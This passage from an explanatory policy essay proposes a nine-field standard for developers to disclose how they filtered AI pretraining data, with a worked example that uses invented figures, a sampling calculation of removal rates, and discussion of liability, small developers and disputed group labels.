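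*Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, gives more practical advice. It tells developers to keep old versions of their summaries, to state when a field doesn't apply, and not to substitute links for answers. It also asks the EU's AI Office to add structured questions, explain what a good answer contains, and test the fields with their intended users. These changes would improve any form, but they wouldn't lead developers to report a removal rate.

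Orr is more interested in the reasons behind the data than in better descriptions of it. He adds that documentation tends to turn an improvised process into a clean, linear story afterward. Orr and Crawford had interviewed dataset creators for *The social construction of datasets* (2024) and found the work messy. A developer that picked its filtering threshold because training was due to start the next day could later describe it as a careful balance, and nobody outside would know.

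Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the steps at which developers can't avoid value-laden choices. Developers would place their own decisions in it and explain them, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured what GPT-6 Astra can do. OpenAI preferred the risk of overstating the model's abilities to the risk of missing one. She thinks that choice is defensible, but nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical setting.

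Setting a filter's threshold involves the same kind of preference between errors as Martino Lena's three examples, though none of them concerns training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows that a developer can explain this preference in two sentences. To study how writing about AI affects a model trained on it, the researchers used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. They write that they accepted more false positives to miss less, and that such a crude filter would probably be unsuitable for a commercial model. Most companies have published less than this about any filter.

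### Nine fields for each important filter

This standard is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator or developer has adopted it. It borrows structured questions from the Accountability Lab, reasons from Orr, and the idea of marking choices as choices from Martino Lena.

A filter would need its own entry if it targets a subject or a kind of speech, or if the developer has reason to know that some class of users would choose, test or use the model differently because of it. When in doubt, developers would give the filter its own entry. All their other filters could share one line giving the total removed. That line is useful for pipelines like the one in *FLUX*, which has dozens of rules, including one on the proportion of blank space that removed only 288 documents.

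| Field | When it applies | What the public gets | What others get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Category, with borderline examples kept and removed | Every entry | Definition and examples; for weapons and hacking, the broad category only | Regulators: labelling instructions |
| 2. Tool, version and threshold | Every entry | Kind of tool, and its name if the tool is public | Regulators: version and threshold |
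| 3. Stage, unit and languages | Every entry | All three, except a weapons filter's weak languages | Regulators: the exceptions |
| 4. Share removed | Every entry | The share, and what it is a share of | Regulators: counts and logs |
| 5. Measured error and differences between groups | When a known class of users, or a group of people the filter is likely to affect, could lose out | Main losses by subject and group | Users under contract: full breakdown. Regulators: labelled samples |
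| 6. Known effects on use | When the developer has measured an effect or has good reason to expect one | A one-sentence warning | Users under contract: test results |
| 7. Who decided, and why | When the filter embodies a value choice | The purpose | Regulators: the team responsible and its reasons |
| 8. Inherited filters | When a dataset arrived already filtered | The dataset's name and version, and what the developer knows about the filter | Users under contract: the supplier's answers |
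| 9. Changes since the last version | Every new model | A list of changes, or "none" | Regulators: earlier entries |

The EU already divides information among readers in this way. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Those companies can also ask for more information. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers who sign should normally reply within 14 days, and they keep old documentation for ten years after releasing a model. The proposed standard would adopt both periods and give anyone who pays the developer for access the right to ask. People who download free weights have no contract, so they would depend on the public column, which is one reason to put as much there as secrecy and security allow.

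The first three fields clarify terms that could describe very different filters. "Not safe for work" might or might not include a page on how to use a condom, and one example on each side of the line makes that clear faster than a longer definition. Naming a public tool matters because two toxicity classifiers flagged largely different sentences in the same text. A threshold means little to a buyer, but a regulator would need it to rerun the filter. Under the third field, Moonshot would have had to explain that it filtered only the later stages of training, and a firm in Mexico would have learned that a filter ignored Spanish.

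A developer must also say what its removal rate is a percentage of. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes cutting 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. Its filter for English removed about 2.5% of the original pool, but roughly 14% of the documents that reached it, because earlier steps had already discarded so much. The standard would use the second percentage and require developers to say which steps came before the filter. The phrase "standard filters" is uninformative without a figure, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested several and found that one left 50.4% of the data and another left 2.1%.

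Some developers already measure errors for their own benefit. *CuraWeb* used samples to measure the precision of each of its rules, then dropped five rules and adjusted the thresholds of three that were deleting too much scientific and technical text. The fifth field would make such findings available to the people who lose the text. It would also cover gaps like the one C4's word list produced between dialects.

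Under the sixth field, a developer that has figures with and without its filter, as Moonshot did and as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2, should share them with its customers. The field wouldn't require anyone to train a second model for comparison.

To answer Orr's point about tidy stories, developers would record their reasons when they make the decision. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes advice to document continuously. The record should state which kind of error the developer preferred and any known loss it accepted, such as when a team learns that its filter deletes medical pages and uses it anyway. Regulators would receive these reasons only where the law allows them to ask, and US law probably doesn't.

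The last two fields are for facts that go missing between documents, such as the origin of a borrowed blocklist. *Olmo 3* is a good model for reporting such borrowing. It names the two earlier datasets, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, that supplied its lists of banned words in web addresses, and reports that filtering with these lists removed roughly 1% of the data. Developers should also point out changes, because even professional investors overlook edits.

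### "We filtered harmful content", rewritten

The developer in the earlier example deleted every page that contained a word from a list of sexual terms and slurs. Its public entry might read as follows, with all figures invented:

> To reduce pornography and abuse, we deleted every English web page containing any word on the Shutterstock list or any of 60 slurs we added. We ran this filter after removing duplicates and before pretraining, and did not run it on books, code or other languages. It deleted 8% of the pages that reached it, including about 69% of pages on sexual health and 1% of pages on programming. It deleted every page that contained a listed slur, whether hostile or friendly. It deleted 20% of pages in African American English and 7% in White-aligned English, as sorted by software that makes mistakes. It kept a clinic's guide to contraception but deleted a guide for teenagers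 that used slang. In our tests, the filtered model gave worse advice on contraception than an unfiltered one. One of our datasets had already been through a toxicity filter, and its supplier could not tell us the threshold. We have added 12 of the 60 slurs since our last model.

Calculating the 69% requires staff to read samples of both the deleted and the kept pages. Suppose a filter deleted 32 million of 400 million pages and kept 368 million. Staff read 1,000 randomly chosen deleted pages and find that 130 are about sexual health, which suggests that the filter deleted about 4.16 million such pages. They then read 10,000 of the kept pages and find 50, which suggests that about 1.84 million survived. The filter therefore deleted roughly 4.16 million of 6 million pages about sexual health, or 69%.

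If the developer had published only the first result, readers would have learned that 13% of deletions were about sexual health. That sounds fairly mild, but it would also be true of a filter that deleted a tenth of all sexual-health pages. The hypothetical statement about biological weapons, in which 600 of 1,000 sampled deletions were ordinary medical or virology papers, has the same flaw. A hospital reading it would learn that the filter deleted medical text, but not whether the filter removed most virology text or very little. The fifth field therefore has to give the share of each subject that the filter removed.

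Estimating the loss for a rare subject precisely takes a large sample. With 10,000 kept pages, the true loss in this example is probably between 62% and 76%. With 1,000 kept pages and five matches, it could be between about 48% and 85%, a range that would still be enough to alarm a sexual-health service.

The sexual-health service now knows to test the chatbot's advice on contraception first, and it can add its own leaflets to the chatbot's sources. Because it pays for access, it can also ask the developer for test results and a finer breakdown, such as whether the filter removed a larger share of pages on emergency contraception than of pages on infections.

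The firm that detects hate speech learns that the model was trained on no English web pages containing the listed slurs, though the slurs may appear in languages or collections the filter skipped. The firm would probably fine-tune the model on posts its own staff have labelled, or look for another model. The filtering matters much less if most of its customers write in Spanish.

A company buying a coding assistant mainly needs to know that the filter skipped code and removed 1% of web pages about programming. Once its staff have read that, they don't need to read further or pay for tests.

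None of them can learn from the entry how the finished product will behave, because later training may have changed its behavior and the entry's test may not resemble the questions the service receives. They still need to test the product, and can use the entry as a guide.

### New boilerplate

Companies would soon learn to complete nine fields without disclosing much. The AI Accountability Lab found that Microsoft, in its disclosure under the European template, wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content.

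Some of this is easy to prevent. Developers should write in the past tense about what they did, and enter a number or the words "not measured". It would also help if a regulator published corrections of poor entries, since companies pay attention when a regulator criticises a prominent competitor.

The borderline examples are more vulnerable, because by the second year every developer might report that it kept a clinic's guide to contraception. The standard should therefore be revised so that developers don't pick their own examples. Developers that filter with a classifier could describe the pages that scored just above and just below the threshold. Developers that use a word list could randomly sample pages that contained a single listed word and compare them with kept pages on the same subject. The rewritten entry doesn't meet this revised standard, because its developer chose a flattering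 example of what it kept.

No such rule works for the seventh field, which asks for the developer's reasons. One company's lawyers will write an acceptable paragraph about balancing safety and usefulness, and other companies will copy it. Regulators could still compare the paragraph with the developer's internal records, but this field is likely to be the least informative of the nine.

### Liability for being specific

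A developer that reports 8% when the true figure is 11% has made a provably false statement, a risk it could have avoided by writing only "filtered for safety". Shen and colleagues describe a similar problem with AB 2013. Full disclosure under that law can expose a company to copyright or privacy claims that cost far more than the penalty for saying too little, so some developers may rationally choose the penalty.

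Filter entries give copyright owners little to use, but they could still lead to claims of deception. A narrow safe harbour would help by protecting a developer from penalties or damages for a wrong figure if it had used the method it described, kept its sample, and corrected the entry within 30 days of discovering the error. It would not cover lies or vague wording, since American judges have tended to be more lenient toward vague warnings than specific ones.

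Under the safe harbour, a hospital that relied on a developer's honest mistake could cancel its contract but couldn't recover its losses. That is probably an acceptable tradeoff for getting figures at all. But only lawmakers can create a safe harbour, so a voluntary version of the standard would leave careful developers more exposed to liability than evasive ones.

### Small developers and missing facts

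Disclosure laws can apply to companies that never filtered any web data. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) explains that AB 2013 covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. A three-person firm that fine-tunes another developer's model can't find out how many pages that developer deleted two years earlier.

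Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a related objection to another Californian bill, AB 412, which would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. He argues on Techdirt that this information often doesn't exist and that requiring it would entrench the largest companies. Facts about filters are easier to obtain, because whoever ran the filter could have counted what it removed, but that doesn't help a small company that builds on someone else's dataset or model.

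Developers should have to report only on filters they ran themselves. The EU's Code takes this approach with companies that modify a model, limiting their duties to the modification. For filters run by others, developers would name the model or dataset and its version, and could write "unknown" once they had asked the supplier. Naming the version takes little effort and lets readers look up the rest, yet the Accountability Lab found that most developers who use Common Crawl don't say which release.

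A large company could exploit this by buying already filtered data and claiming not to know how it was filtered. A developer that pays for a dataset should have to request the filtering record as part of the purchase. American courts might not let a state make the developer publish a supplier's figures, but the dataset's name is a fact about the developer's own product.

Measuring errors also costs money. If labelling a page by subject takes a minute and labour costs $40 an hour, the 11,000 pages in the example would take 183 hours and cost about $7,300. That is trivial for a company training a large model, but a heavy expense for volunteers. Small developers could enter "not measured" in the fifth field, but their users would be no better informed than before.

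The remaining fields look manageable. The AI Accountability Lab gives Pleias, a small open developer, an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, while most of OpenAI's models get a C+ and a D+. This suggests that the largest companies' answers aren't short for lack of staff. It doesn't prove that the work is easy, because open developers have fewer secrets to protect and may face fewer lawsuits.

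### Disputed labels

To report how often a filter wrongly deletes a group's writing, a developer has to decide who belongs to the group and which deletions were wrong, and people disagree about both. The two students in the 2026 audit agreed only moderately on what to remove, and the software that sorted C4's pages by dialect may have misclassified swearing as dialect.

The standard would be better if it asked for removal rates for groups instead of error rates. "The filter deleted 20% of pages that this software labels African American English" is true even if the software identifies the dialect poorly, as long as the developer names the software. For error rates by subject, the developer should say who labelled the sample and how often the labellers agreed with each other, much as data statements describe their annotators.

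Outside groups could also supply their own labels. A community organisation might send a developer 500 pages that its members consider ordinary writing, and the developer would run the filter on them and publish how many it deleted. This would avoid an argument about definitions, because readers could judge the pages for themselves. An organisation could submit unusually provocative pages to make a filter look bad, so it would have to publish the whole set. Private weapons filters would have to be exempt, since the results could reveal what triggers them.

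Developers could report removal rates for pages that mention gay people, but not for pages that gay people wrote. They usually can't tell an author's sexual orientation or religion from a web page, and privacy law gives them good reason not to guess. Choosing which groups to count is also a value choice, and an American state that made it might face the same legal problems as California's law on hate speech reports. A court is most likely to strike down the part of the standard that covers group differences.

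### Readers who never look

Almost no member of the public will read a filter entry. Shen and colleagues note that American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms and still not understand the risks of a loan. They recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits instead.

That requires the entries to be easy to find and compare. Maynard points out that nobody maintains an official list of the European summaries, and the Accountability Lab found some of them almost by accident. The lab favours a central website, as do Shen and colleagues. Developers should submit their entries there as structured data, so that a health charity could list every model whose filter removed more than half of the pages on contraception. Limiting each filter's public entry to 200 words would also help, and the rewritten entry is close to that length.

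Shen and colleagues warn that disclosure puts little pressure on companies when they all follow the same practice. Even a well-informed buyer may then have no alternative.

A small experiment could help show whether professional buyers would use the entries. Researchers could give 100 procurement officers the sentence "we filtered harmful content" and another 100 the rewritten entry, then ask each officer to plan $20,000 worth of tests for a sexual-health chatbot. If the second group was no more likely to test the chatbot's advice on contraception, the nine fields would need redesigning before anyone made them compulsory.
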